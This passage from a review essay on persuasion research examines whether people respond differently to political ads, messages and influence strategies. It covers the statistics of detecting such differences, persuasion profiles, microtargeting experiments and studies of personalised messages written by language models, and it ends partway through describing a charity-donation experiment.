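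The average advertisement moved the candidate's rating by 0.05 points in the direction its makers wanted. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero in this study. After allowing for chance, the researchers estimated that the standard deviation of effects across experiments was 0.07 points for ratings and 2 percentage points for voting intentions.

The table shows how much the effect on ratings differed by viewer, advertisement and context. A positive number means a larger effect in the first group named.

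| Comparison | Difference in effect, rating points (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Democrats against Republicans | 0.035 (0.035) |
| Independents against Republicans | 0.023 (0.051) |
| Closely contested states against others | −0.008 (0.033) |
| Attacks against positive advertisements | −0.017 (0.046) |
| Outside groups' advertisements against candidates' own | −0.012 (0.043) |
| General election against primaries | 0.123 (0.067) |

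None of these differences is statistically significant. The largest, between the general election and the primaries, is only an eighth of a point on a five-point scale.

The study also suggests how researchers might have come to expect large differences. Only four of the weekly effects on ratings were clearly distinguishable from zero, and three of those were negative. The largest positive effect was 0.43 points, according to *Errata*, a list of corrections to the paper. If journals had published only these four results, theorists would have tried to explain why advertisements backfire in May and work in late October. When all 59 results are considered together, the extremes look like ordinary sampling error.

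One result does support matching the message to the person. Pro-Democratic advertisements, including attacks on Donald Trump, moved Democrats' voting intentions by 2.7 points in the intended direction. Pro-Republican advertisements moved them by 2.3 points in the wrong direction, though that shift could be due to chance. The 5-point gap is about seven times the average effect. Republicans showed no such pattern, and their ratings moved by 0.04 to 0.05 points after either kind of advertisement.

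Hillary Clinton's campaign could have made little use of this finding, since it would never have sent anyone a pro-Trump advertisement. Choosing a speaker who resembles the listener demographically doesn't look promising either. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* bases the conclusion in its title on eight experiments about transphobia, abortion, immigration and hostility between parties.

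Even if people respond much alike, some advertisements can persuade them better than others. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran on 617 advertisements, with over 500,000 respondents. They found small but politically meaningful differences in how persuasive the advertisements were, which existing theories predicted poorly. A campaign may therefore do well to test several advertisements and show the most persuasive one to everyone.

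### Choosing between messages

If known characteristics of people and situations determined which message works, advice about messages should become more reliable when it specifies the audience and conditions. O'Keefe and Hoeken tested this with their 30 message-writing choices. For each choice, they calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. Stories, for example, were slightly more persuasive than other formats on average (r = .07), but the interval ran from −.11 to .24, so a campaigner who switches to a story could easily end up with a less persuasive message.

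| Conditions specified | Average effects examined | Prediction intervals that include both positive and negative effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 93% |
| One | 93 | 97% |
| Two | 214 | 99% |

Specifying conditions, such as the audience's sex or the medium, didn't make the advice more dependable or the effects much larger. When O'Keefe and Hoeken took the most favourable single condition for each choice, the average r typically rose by only .06. Including more evidence was one of the few dependable choices, with an average r of .23 and an interval from .04 to .40.

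These results give little support to choosing messages using a short list of known moderators, but they don't show that people respond alike. The wide intervals mean that the advantage of one message over another varies a good deal between studies, and some of that variation could come from differences between participants. O'Keefe and Hoeken had enough studies to examine single conditions for only 15 of the 30 choices, and pairs of conditions for only nine. Most of the conditions were ones that reviewers could easily identify from a published report. They accept that subtler conditions, or combinations of three or more, might do better.

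### Objections and replies

People's responses may differ more by traits other than party, age and education. The advertisement experiments didn't measure need for cognition, personality or moral values, the traits that the theories of fit rely on, because Coppock and colleagues spent their budget on many short surveys rather than a few long ones. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe field experiments in which the canvassing organisation Working America identified groups of persuadable voters and then concentrated on them. In one state, this gained an estimated 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. The same groups stayed persuadable until election day, so the initial results were probably not due to chance.

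Coppock and colleagues reply in the 2018 paper that differences can't be very large if detecting them takes a very large sample. They also doubt that unmeasured characteristics matter much, because responses varied little across the ones they could measure. The first reply is sound for the groups they compared. The second is weaker, because we can learn little from a person's age or party about how much they enjoy thinking.

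A different objection is that when a message has a tiny effect, differences in how people respond to it are likely to be small too. If an advertisement moves one group by 0.5 percentage points and another by 1, the second group is twice as persuadable, but an experiment with 1,000 people will rarely detect the difference. The flat-tax article had a much larger effect, and the gap between the parties was clear.

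The advertisement study tested whether small average effects conceal large effects that cancel out, and it found little sign of them. But when the researchers divided each experiment's viewers by party and by whether they lived in a contested state, the estimated standard deviation of the effects on ratings rose to 0.15 points. That is small on a five-point scale, but three times the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, more than a third of them were below zero. The study therefore supports the claim that effects are small much better than the claim that they are similar.

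Backlash may also occur, but rarely. Coppock cites several studies that report finding it and accepts that it has probably happened. In the book *False Alarm*, however, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested more than 50 corrections of false claims and found no case of it. Surveys might be too calm to provoke backlash, so in one experiment for the dissertation Coppock randomly placed some participants in a more contentious setting before they saw information about global warming. Their views still moved towards the evidence.

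The absence of backlash doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. In the discussion with Coppock, the political scientist Andrew Little argues that motivated reasoning often weakens the effect of unwelcome information without reversing it. The hypothesis excludes group cues, which are messages about who supports a policy. When people learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, support usually rises among Republicans and falls among Democrats. Sides and Eunji Kim point out that most political messages outside experiments contain such cues. Druckman replies that arguments can still matter when cues are present.

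### Groups and individuals

Almost all this evidence is about the average responses of groups, which can be the same even when individuals respond very differently. For example, a message could move both parties by an average of 2 points even if some members of each moved much more than others.

| | Half of each party | Other half of each party | Average in each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals respond alike | 2 | 2 | 2 |
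| Individuals differ | 5 | −1 | 2 |

An experiment that compared the parties would find perfectly parallel persuasion in both cases. In the second, the message backfires on half the population.

Even if the strong responders were somewhat more common in one party, the comparison would show little. The gap between two groups' average effects is

(share of strong responders in group 1 − share in group 2) × difference in response

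If a message moved strong responders 6 points more than other people, and strong responders made up 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans, the average effect would differ between the parties by only 0.10 × 6 = 0.6 points. A trait can therefore strongly affect how much people are persuaded even when a comparison of parties shows almost no difference.

Writers on both sides often treat the two claims as one. Coppock claimed in a 2019 draft of the book that everyone moves in the same direction by about the same amount, but made the claim about people from different groups in the 2021 draft. The advertisement paper concludes that effects don't vary greatly "from person to person", which is more than its comparisons of parties and states can show. The dissertation is more careful and claims to estimate only average effects for groups.

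## How much people differ, and how an experiment could tell

Averages can hide individual differences on yes-or-no questions too. Suppose 50% of a control group support a new tram line, compared with 55% of people who read a leaflet about it. The leaflet may have won over 5% of its readers and put off nobody, or it may have won over 50% and put off 45%, changing nearly everyone's answer. Because nobody can both read the leaflet and not read it, researchers can't identify the individuals whose answers it changed. The two percentages are compatible with both explanations, so someone who thinks people respond much alike will favour the first, while someone who thinks persuasion depends on how well a message fits the person will suspect something closer to the second.

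### Why before-and-after change misleads

Asking people the same question before and after a message doesn't solve the problem, because their answers vary from day to day anyway. Someone who usually rates the tram line 50 out of 100 may give it 30 in a bad mood, and will probably rate it higher next time. People with extreme first answers therefore tend to give less extreme second ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

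In a hypothetical experiment, people give a rating twice. Without a leaflet, the average is 50 both times and people's two ratings correlate at .8, so those who start 20 points from the average are, on average, 16 points from it the second time. The leaflet raises everyone's rating by exactly 5 points.

| First rating | Second rating, no leaflet | Second rating, leaflet | Change after leaflet | True effect |
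|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 39 | +9 | 5 |
| 70 | 66 | 71 | +1 | 5 |

Opponents of the tram look nine times as persuadable as supporters if we judge them by how much their ratings changed. This difference is misleading. Comparing opponents and supporters with people in the control group who gave the same first rating corrects the error for each group, but not for individuals.

### Comparing the spread of answers

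If a message affects people differently, it will usually also alter how widely their answers spread. A reader's rating is what they would have said anyway plus the effect of the message, so

variance with message = variance without message + variance of effects + 2 × covariance

where variance is the standard deviation squared, and the covariance is positive if people who would have given higher ratings anyway are also moved more.

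Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 in the control group and 25.5 in the treatment group. If the message's effects are unrelated to the ratings people would have given without it, the covariance is zero and the variance of effects is 25.5² − 25², or about 25, which gives a standard deviation of about 5. If the effects also average 5 points and follow a bell curve, the message backfires on about 16% of people, even though the spread of ratings hardly changed.

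The result depends heavily on the assumption about covariance. If effects correlate at −.3 with the ratings people would otherwise have given, the same two spreads imply that effects have a standard deviation of about 16.5. At +.3, the figure is about 1.5. Without any assumption, it could be anything from 0.5 to 50.5. A negative correlation is quite likely, because someone who would have given a rating of 95 can rise by only 5 points, while an opponent can rise much further. If the correlation were −.2, effects could have a standard deviation of 10 even if the two groups had identical spreads.

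The method also needs a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between spreads of 25 and 25.5, an experiment would need about 20,000 people in each group, compared with about 400 to detect an average effect of 5 points. If researchers also ask everyone the same question beforehand, and those answers correlate at .8 with the later ones, they can remove the predictable part of the spread and need only about 2,800 in each group. Similar spreads in an ordinary survey experiment are therefore weak evidence that everyone responds alike.

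### Testing a moderator

Researchers can instead choose a characteristic, such as extraversion, and test whether a message works better on people who have it than on people who don't. The difference in the message's effect between the two groups is called an interaction. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why such differences are hard to detect in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

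Suppose N people take part, half of them get the message, and half of each group are extraverts. If answers have a standard deviation of σ, the average effect compares two averages of N/2 people each, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction compares four averages of N/4 people each, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, it is a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so an experiment needs 4², or 16, times as many people to detect the interaction as reliably as the average effect.

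The multiple depends on how much the effects differ:

| Effect on extraverts | Effect on others | Average effect | Interaction | People needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 18 | 20 | 4 | 100 times |
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | The same number |

An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. Gelman calculates that when such an experiment finds a significant interaction, the estimate will be, on average, more than three times the true size.

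An experiment needs about 3,100 people to detect an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations, Coppock's figure for a typical op-ed or advertisement. If the effect is 0.125 standard deviations in one half of the population and 0.075 in the other, detecting the difference takes about 50,000 people. Coppock's finding that groups respond similarly therefore doesn't rule out modest differences between them.

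Small experiments nevertheless often report interactions. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn suggests that some of these come from researchers who try several analyses until one finds an interaction. Others come from a mistake in reasoning. Suppose a message has an effect of 5 points on women and 3 on men, each with a standard error of 2. The first effect is statistically significant and the second isn't, so a researcher may conclude that the message works only on women. But the difference between the two effects is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, which could easily be chance.

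A recent experiment shows how hard such results can be to interpret. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified foods with one of four versions of a chatbot. They expected people who trusted science and were familiar with AI to respond more to personalised versions. But among participants who saw the foods as risky, trust in science and experience with AI were associated with smaller effects, while knowledge about AI was associated with larger ones. There may be a reason why experience and knowledge work in opposite directions, but it would be sensible to replicate the result before looking for an explanation, because each version had only about 200 participants, and fewer once the researchers divided them by their views.

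The factor of 16 applies when a message works fairly similarly on both groups. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the sample an experiment needs depends on the shape of the interaction, and strong fit should be easier to detect. In the earlier example of insulation leaflets, the money leaflet beats the climate leaflet by 4 points for Ana and loses by 4 points for Ben, so the average difference between the leaflets is zero and the interaction is 8 points. A large experiment that finds no sign of such a reversal is good evidence against strong fit on the trait it measured, but it could still have missed mild fit.

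### Showing the same person many messages

A moderator test can find only differences that are related to a characteristic the researchers measured. Showing each person many messages can reveal differences without measuring any such characteristic. Suppose every participant rates 20 products in random order, ten with an expert's endorsement and ten without. The gap between a person's two average ratings estimates how that person responds to endorsements. Averaging removes much of the day-to-day noise, but it doesn't show the effect of any single message, and the estimate assumes that earlier messages don't change responses to later ones.

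The remaining noise makes people look more different than they are. Suppose true effects average 5 points with a standard deviation of 5, and each person's estimate has a standard error of 10. The estimates will then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or about 11.2, and about 33% of them will be negative, compared with only 16% of the true effects.

Researchers can separate real differences from noise by repeating the experiment a week later. The noise in the second set of estimates is unrelated to the noise in the first, so only lasting differences between people will make the two sets correlate. In this example the correlation would be .20, and multiplying it by the variance of the estimates (125) gives the variance of the true effects (25). Unlike the comparison of spreads, this calculation doesn't depend on whether effects are related to what people would otherwise have said.

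If the same design includes several kinds of message, it can also separate general persuadability from fit, by showing whether the people who respond to expert endorsements also respond to bestseller labels.

### Effects estimated person by person

Patti Valkenburg, Ine Beyens and their colleagues have gone furthest in estimating effects for individuals. They study how social media affects teenagers' well-being rather than persuasion, but the statistical problem is the same. In their person-specific view, an average effect near zero may describe hardly anyone, because some people benefit while others are harmed.

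Valkenburg et al. (2021), in *Social media use and adolescents' self-esteem*, questioned 387 Dutch adolescents up to six times a day for three weeks and collected about 90 answers from each. For each participant, they estimated a standardised slope β, which measures how closely changes in self-esteem followed changes in social media use. The table compares the results with those for two other relationships, from Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers (2024), in *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects*, and Valkenburg et al. (2021), in *Adolescents' social media experiences and their self-esteem*.

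| Relationship | Negative | None or very small | Positive | Counted as very small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media use and self-esteem | 8% | 88% | 4% | β between −.10 and .10 |
| Browsing and well-being | 20% | 60% | 20% | β between −.05 and .05 |
| More positive online experiences and self-esteem | 3% | 19% | 78% | β between −.05 and .05 |

The last row shows that some influences work in the same direction on most people. The other two rows are harder to compare because a narrower definition of "very small" puts fewer people in the middle column, even if the people are no different.

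Noise may explain much of the 20% on each side in the browsing study. Only 5% of participants had a statistically significant negative effect, and only 3% a significant positive one. If browsing affected nobody and researchers tested each person separately, chance would produce significant results for about 2.5% of people in each direction. The researchers' model should produce fewer false alarms, because it pulls noisy estimates towards the average. Valkenburg and colleagues argue that even 5% would amount to nearly four million young Americans, so it matters whether the figure is right.

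They also report that only 9% of individual estimates fell inside the 95% interval for the average effect, and infer that the average person is rare. This is a weak argument because the interval describes uncertainty about the average and narrows as more people take part. With enough participants, almost nobody's estimate would fall inside it, even if people were nearly identical.

In *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025) reanalysed an earlier study from the same programme. In that study, 46% of 63 adolescents seemed to feel better after passive social media use, 10% worse and 44% no different. After accounting for the uncertainty of each estimate, Vuorre and colleagues could be confident of a noticeable effect for only one adolescent. The results for the other 62 were inconclusive, so those adolescents may or may not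 have been affected.

Noise can also lead researchers to underestimate how much people differ. Raw estimates vary too much, but estimates that a model has pulled towards the average vary too little. In the reanalysis, these adjusted estimates had a standard deviation of 0.27 points on a seven-point scale, whereas the model's estimate for the population was 0.42. Using the population figure and their own definition of a noticeable effect, Vuorre and colleagues estimated that 23% of adolescents would feel worse (plausible range 8% to 39%), more than twice the original figure. A study can therefore provide good evidence that people differ but very little evidence about how any particular person responds.

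Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media*, recommend describing the differences with the range that contains 95% of people's effects. In their example, from the same study, the average effect is 0.06 points and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the range is 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.24, or −0.41 to 0.53. About a fifth of people differ from the average by more than 0.3 points, but almost nobody has an effect as large as one point. Whether this variation matters depends on the smallest effect worth caring about, which Johannes and colleagues ask researchers to decide in advance.

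A newer study by Valkenburg's group, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (2026), analysed 44,211 daily diaries from 479 adolescents over 100 days. It found negative effects on well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends together in 60% of the adolescents, and a mixture of harms and benefits in another 13.6%. The earlier shares of 8% and 20% came from shorter studies of single outcomes, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the large gap suggests that such shares depend a good deal on how researchers measure them.

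Another problem with all these studies is that adolescents chose when to go online, and a bad mood may have led them to browse. The estimates therefore describe associations, and differences between people may partly reflect different reasons for using social media. Experiments on persuasion can avoid this problem.

### How much responses to influence strategies vary

Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles applied the same approach to persuasion and chose the messages themselves. In the first experiment in their paper *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, 179 students rated 14 science-fiction books. A line above each description gave a reason for recommending the book. Some lines appealed to authority, some to scarcity and some to consensus ("Over a million copies sold!"), while control lines used none of these strategies. Each student saw two books with each strategy.

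Authority and consensus both raised ratings on average. But the estimated effect of consensus was negative for 41% of students, and significantly negative for 23 students (13% of the total). Kaptein and Eckles expected the 41% to be too high, since it includes noise and passing moods. The 13% is more convincing because it is about five times what chance would usually produce. But each estimate relied on only two books with the strategy, so it also depended on whether the student liked those two books.

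Kaptein and Eckles then compared three statistical models. In the first, each strategy had the same effect on everyone. In the second, some students responded more than others to all the strategies, as the trait view predicts. In the third, each student could respond differently to each strategy. The third model fitted best. Students who responded well to one strategy tended to respond somewhat better to the others, but for some students authority lowered ratings while consensus raised them. This suggests that a student's response depends both on general persuadability and on how well the strategy suits that student.

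The second experiment tested whether these differences last. Seventy students visited an online bookshop in three sessions about a week apart and rated 18 books. Kaptein and Eckles randomly paired books with strategies, so students' taste in books is a less likely explanation for the differences. The differences were nearly as large as in the first experiment, so moods probably weren't their main cause. Because every book came with a strategy, the experiment could show that students consistently responded better to one strategy than another, but it couldn't confirm that the wrong strategy is worse than none.

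### Persuasion profiles

If people respond consistently to different strategies, a persuader can keep a record of what has worked on each person. Kaptein and Eckles call this a persuasion profile. It contains estimates of how well each strategy works on that person, and a program updates them after every attempt.

Suppose 10% of a bookshop's customers click on emails that quote an expert (authority), and 10% click on emails that mention high sales (consensus). The program starts a new customer at 10% for both strategies and treats each figure as if it came from 20 earlier emails, two of which the customer clicked. If the customer clicks on three of the first five expert emails, the estimate for authority rises to (2 + 3) / (20 + 5), or 20%. If the customer ignores five emails that mention high sales, the estimate for consensus falls to 2/25, or 8%.

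The next email should probably quote an expert, but the program shouldn't give up on consensus, because those five failures may have been bad luck. One solution is to make the chance of using each strategy equal to the chance that it is the best. The program then experiments a lot with new customers and less as the evidence builds up. Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, tried persuasion profiles in email reminders in a field trial with 1,129 people.

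A profile of one person remains uncertain for a long time. If a customer really clicks on 20% of expert emails and 10% of sales emails, a shop would have to send about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more than any customer would put up with. Profiles are more useful to a shop with thousands of customers, which can profit from guesses only slightly better than chance.

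### Questionnaires or behaviour

A questionnaire could provide a profile of a person before the first message. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* calls profiles based on questionnaires explicit and those based on behaviour implicit. The usual questionnaire, the Susceptibility to Persuasion Scale (STPS, not to be confused with the StP-II), has separate statements for each strategy, such as "I am very inclined to listen to authority figures."

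The scale had some success in *Adaptive persuasive systems*, a two-week experiment in which 73 people received text messages intended to reduce snacking. People whose messages used strategies that suited their scores cut down more than people who got random or unsuitable strategies. The result is encouraging because it concerns what people ate, but the groups were small, and random strategies are easier to beat than the single strategy that works best on average.

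*Exploring susceptibility measures to persuasion* found less support. It used the STPS statements, with additions for a seventh strategy, unity, which appeals to a shared identity. After answering them, 302 people each received one of seven messages encouraging them to take an optional personality test, and 53% did so. The messages differed in how well they worked, but a person's score did not significantly predict their response to the matching message for any of the five strategies that the questionnaire could measure separately. Only 32 to 59 people received each of those messages, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

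People with higher scores for unity, scarcity or consensus were slightly more likely to take the test whichever message they got (correlations of about .1). The questionnaire may have measured a general willingness to go along with requests rather than susceptibility to particular strategies. Some of these people might also have taken the test without any encouragement, which the study couldn't check because no group received a plain request.

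Behaviour is more direct evidence than questionnaire answers, as it is for general persuadability, but it may not transfer to other settings. A preference for expert recommendations in a bookshop may not predict whom someone believes about vaccines. A sensible program could base its first estimates on questionnaire answers and correct them as it observes behaviour.

### How much of the variation traits predict

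The bookshop experiments provide good evidence that responses to influence strategies differ and that some of the difference lasts for weeks. The size of the differences is much less certain. If effects follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is slightly smaller than the average effect when 13% of them are negative, but four or five times the average effect when 41% are. The evidence is weaker still for arguments about politics or health, because even Janis and Field's test had no control group.

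Known traits, including need for cognition and the Big Five, predicted only a small part of the differences in the bookshop experiments. Narrower measures may predict more of them. Valkenburg and colleagues found that browsing had a negative effect on well-being in 25% of adolescents who felt envious while browsing, compared with 13% of those who didn't.

Suppose a message moves people by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 across people, and a trait correlates at .2 with the effect, which would be a good result for a questionnaire. People one standard deviation above average on the trait will move by 6 points on average, and people one standard deviation below by 4. A campaigner who knew everyone's score would expect the message to work on nearly all of them, but would have little idea which 16% it would push in the opposite direction.

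## Whether a personalised message beats the best general one

Even if people respond differently to messages, a persuader gains from personalising only if the personalised message does better than the one it replaces. Suppose a personalised message moves people by 6 points on a 100-point scale. The table compares it with three other messages. The last column shows how many people would have to read each message for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points.

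| Comparison message | Its effect | Benefit of matching | People needed per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched | 2 | 4 | 610 |
| Average general message | 4 | 2 | 2,450 |
| Best general message | 5 | 1 | 9,800 |

All three benefits are correct, but the one in the last row matters most in practice, because a campaign that didn't personalise would send everyone its best general message. It is also the hardest to detect.

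Published estimates can vary just as much, depending on which advertisements are compared. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four studies of political advertisements that an AI had adapted to personality. It also simulates how many more people out of 100,000 would rate an advertisement above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale. Replacing an advertisement that has a typical degree of mismatch with a perfectly matched one adds 2,490 people, while replacing the worst match with the best adds 11,405, more than four times as many.

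Comparing a personalised message with a random one is another easy test. In an experiment for *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) showed people one of five advertisements against Joe Biden during the 2020 US election. A statistical model chose the advertisement for some viewers, and the others saw a random one. Jacobs-Harukawa found that targeting raised the share opposed to Biden by 8.7 percentage points among people without a party who had not yet voted. But if one advertisement was much better than the other four, showing it to everyone could have produced part of this gain.

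### The gain from matching and the harm from mismatching

A mismatched message may fail to interest people, or it may put them off, so *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* distinguishes three kinds of message. A matched message supports the recipient's motives, a non-matched message does not address them, and an actively mismatched message conflicts with them. For example, an appeal saying that volunteering helps people find jobs is non-matched for someone with no interest in a career. An appeal to put aside selfish desires is actively mismatched for someone who hopes to benefit from volunteering.

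In the first of two experiments, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder asked 689 Americans how much each of six motives for volunteering mattered to them. They counted a motive as dominant if a person rated it above their own average. Each person then read one of seven descriptions of an imaginary environmental organisation and said whether they would volunteer for it. People were less willing when the description conflicted with one of their motives than when it was non-matched, and least willing when it conflicted with a dominant motive. Because the comparison was with a non-matched description, this means that mismatching reduced willingness rather than just failing to increase it.

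The second experiment included all three kinds of message. It tested political appeals on 1,101 Americans, split about equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Appeals to the other side's values reduced persuasion more than appeals to people's own values increased it. Comparing only these two kinds of appeal would have made matching look more effective than it was, because most of the gap came from mismatching.

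This matters to anyone whose information about recipients is unreliable. If a match gains g points over a general message, a mismatch loses h points, and the persuader guesses right with probability p, then personalising helps on average only if

p > h / (g + h)

In the example at the start of this section, a match gains 2 points over the average general message and a mismatch loses 2, so personalising helps on average only if the persuader picks the matching message more than half the time. Against the best general message, a match gains 1 point and a mismatch loses 3, so the persuader has to pick correctly more than 75% of the time.

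Such mistakes also happen when a message reaches people outside its intended audience. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) describes a study by Hersh and Schaffner in which appeals to groups such as Latinos and born-again Christians hardly persuaded members of those groups but significantly put off other people. In a study by Flores and Coppock, Spanish-language advertisements raised support for candidates among bilingual viewers and lowered it among viewers who spoke only English.

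### Choosing from tested advertisements

In 2023 Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues published a test of political microtargeting that compared targeted advertisements with the best general one. According to MIT News, they first recruited over 23,000 people. Some read only basic information about either an immigration bill or a universal basic income, while the rest also watched one of many video advertisements for the policy. This let the researchers estimate how much each advertisement persuaded people with different characteristics, and they trained a machine-learning model on the results.

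They then recruited over 5,000 new people and randomly assigned them to four groups. A control group again read only the basic information. The other three groups saw a random advertisement, the one that had worked best overall, or the one the model predicted would work best on someone like them. Using new people was important because the top result in a large test is usually partly due to chance. Comparing the advertisements on the original data would have exaggerated the effects of both the best general advertisement and the targeted ones.

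Targeted advertisements were about 70% more persuasive than the best general one and, as Druckman reports, about 200% more persuasive than a random one. If a random advertisement moves people by 1 point, the best general one would move them by about 1.8 points and a targeted one by 3. About 0.8 of the 2 points gained would come from choosing the best general advertisement, which required no personal data.

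The benefit of targeting differed substantially between the two policies. Targeting has no benefit when the same advertisement works best on every group, and this may have been closer to true for one policy than the other because the advertisements used different arguments for each. In another experiment, with advertisements about several issues, targeting did no better than the best single advertisement.

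The researchers also varied how many characteristics the model used, from one to four, and found that one worked as well as more. The first characteristic, such as party, may capture most of the useful differences between people. Adding characteristics also makes the estimates less reliable. Druckman puts the number of messages at 26, so each had fewer than 900 viewers on average. Splitting those viewers by one two-way characteristic leaves about 440 people per group, and splitting them by four leaves about 55. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of a group's average rises from about 1.2 points to 3.4, which is probably larger than most differences between the messages. A machine-learning model can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by using data from one group to make predictions about others.

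Few campaigns could easily copy this method. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that an online seller can see who buys a product and use that to improve its targeting, but a political campaign rarely finds out whose opinion it changed.

### Messages written by language models

A language model can write a new message for each person without anyone first testing a library of advertisements on thousands of people. But it has to predict from a description of each person what will persuade them, whereas Tappin and colleagues measured this.

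Early results with personality were encouraging. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. In the first, they gave GPT-3 short instructions such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic." They showed 120 people pairs of advertisements, one for each end of a trait, and asked which was more effective. People who were more open, conscientious or extraverted tended to prefer the advertisement written for people like them, with standardised slopes between 0.29 and 0.40. Agreeableness made no detectable difference.

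When Matz and colleagues repeated the study with 471 people, the three slopes fell to between 0.16 and 0.29. The preferences persisted even when the researchers told people that an AI had written the advertisements for different personalities. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found something similar for political advertisements. These results suggest that people don't always reject a message when they know it was matched to them.

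These first two studies by Matz and colleagues have the same weaknesses as the earlier test of five phone advertisements. People compared the advertisements side by side, and none was meant for everyone.

#### Personal data against no personal data

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a larger and harder test. They asked GPT-4 to write arguments of about 200 words for positions on four political issues. GPT-4 received between one and nine correct details about some of the 8,587 participants, such as their age, religion or party, and incorrect details or none about others. A control group gave its opinions without reading an argument. The table shows how much each kind of message raised agreement, in percentage points.

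| Issue | No personal data | Correct data | Incorrect data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, messages based on correct data did slightly worse than general ones, although the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from about 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better. On China and NATO, the general messages were significantly more persuasive. Each additional fact about the reader raised the effect by only 0.13 points, which is also consistent with no benefit.

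Hackenburg and Margetts's "best message" was the general message GPT-4 wrote without personal data. Unlike Tappin and colleagues, they did not test several general messages and pick the best one. Their personalised messages therefore failed to beat a general message that further testing might have improved.

The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe, or put readers off by writing for a stereotype of their group. The personalisation was also subtle. GPT-4 was told not to mention the personal facts. Readers of correctly personalised messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of general ones to say that the message would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to them.

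Teeny and Matz objected that the experiment could not show that AI makes personalisation ineffective. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), and pointed out that they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

#### Customising the same argument

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result on two other issues. They asked 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about how much teachers' political views should affect schools, and had GPT-4 argue against each person's position. Some people received a general message, and others one based on what they had said about themselves at the start. Two more groups had short conversations with GPT-4. The persuasive messages generally moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the customised ones had no clear advantage.

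Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. They would probably have noticed if customising had doubled a 2.5-point effect, but they could have missed a 1-point gain, which would be small in absolute terms but large compared with the general message's effect.

They also used a language model to summarise each message's main argument in a sentence. The summaries of the customised and general messages overlapped heavily, although the full texts were distinguishable. This makes the comparison fairer, because neither set of messages had much better arguments. But it also suggests that GPT-4 mostly customised the presentation. If Ana cares about money and Ben about the climate, rewriting the same argument about heating bills for each of them is a weak test of whether matching a message to a person makes it more persuasive.

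Changing the argument creates a different problem, because one version may be more popular overall. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports a study in China in which GPT-4 wrote messages promoting a smartwatch and a flu vaccine to people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. The smartwatch message for less open people described health monitoring and mobile payments, while the one for more open people called the watch "a timepiece of art". Participants as a whole preferred the practical message. Matching had a detectable effect in only one of the four combinations of product and trait.

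Xu and colleagues then told GPT-4 which features every version had to mention and let it vary the style. Matching effects became more consistent. But in a third study, some styles, such as an extraverted style for a music festival, still appealed to people whatever their personality. A persuader who noticed this could send everyone the extraverted version. Participants compared messages side by side, so these results are also stronger evidence about preferences than about persuasion.

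### Personalised appeals for donations

Two experiments from 2026 measured what people did with money as well as what they thought of the messages. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave each participant a 10-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity had a short social media post written by a person or by GPT-4.5. Every participant saw general posts, posts personalised to their age, sex, politics and religiosity, and posts personalised to someone very different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would also see posts written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

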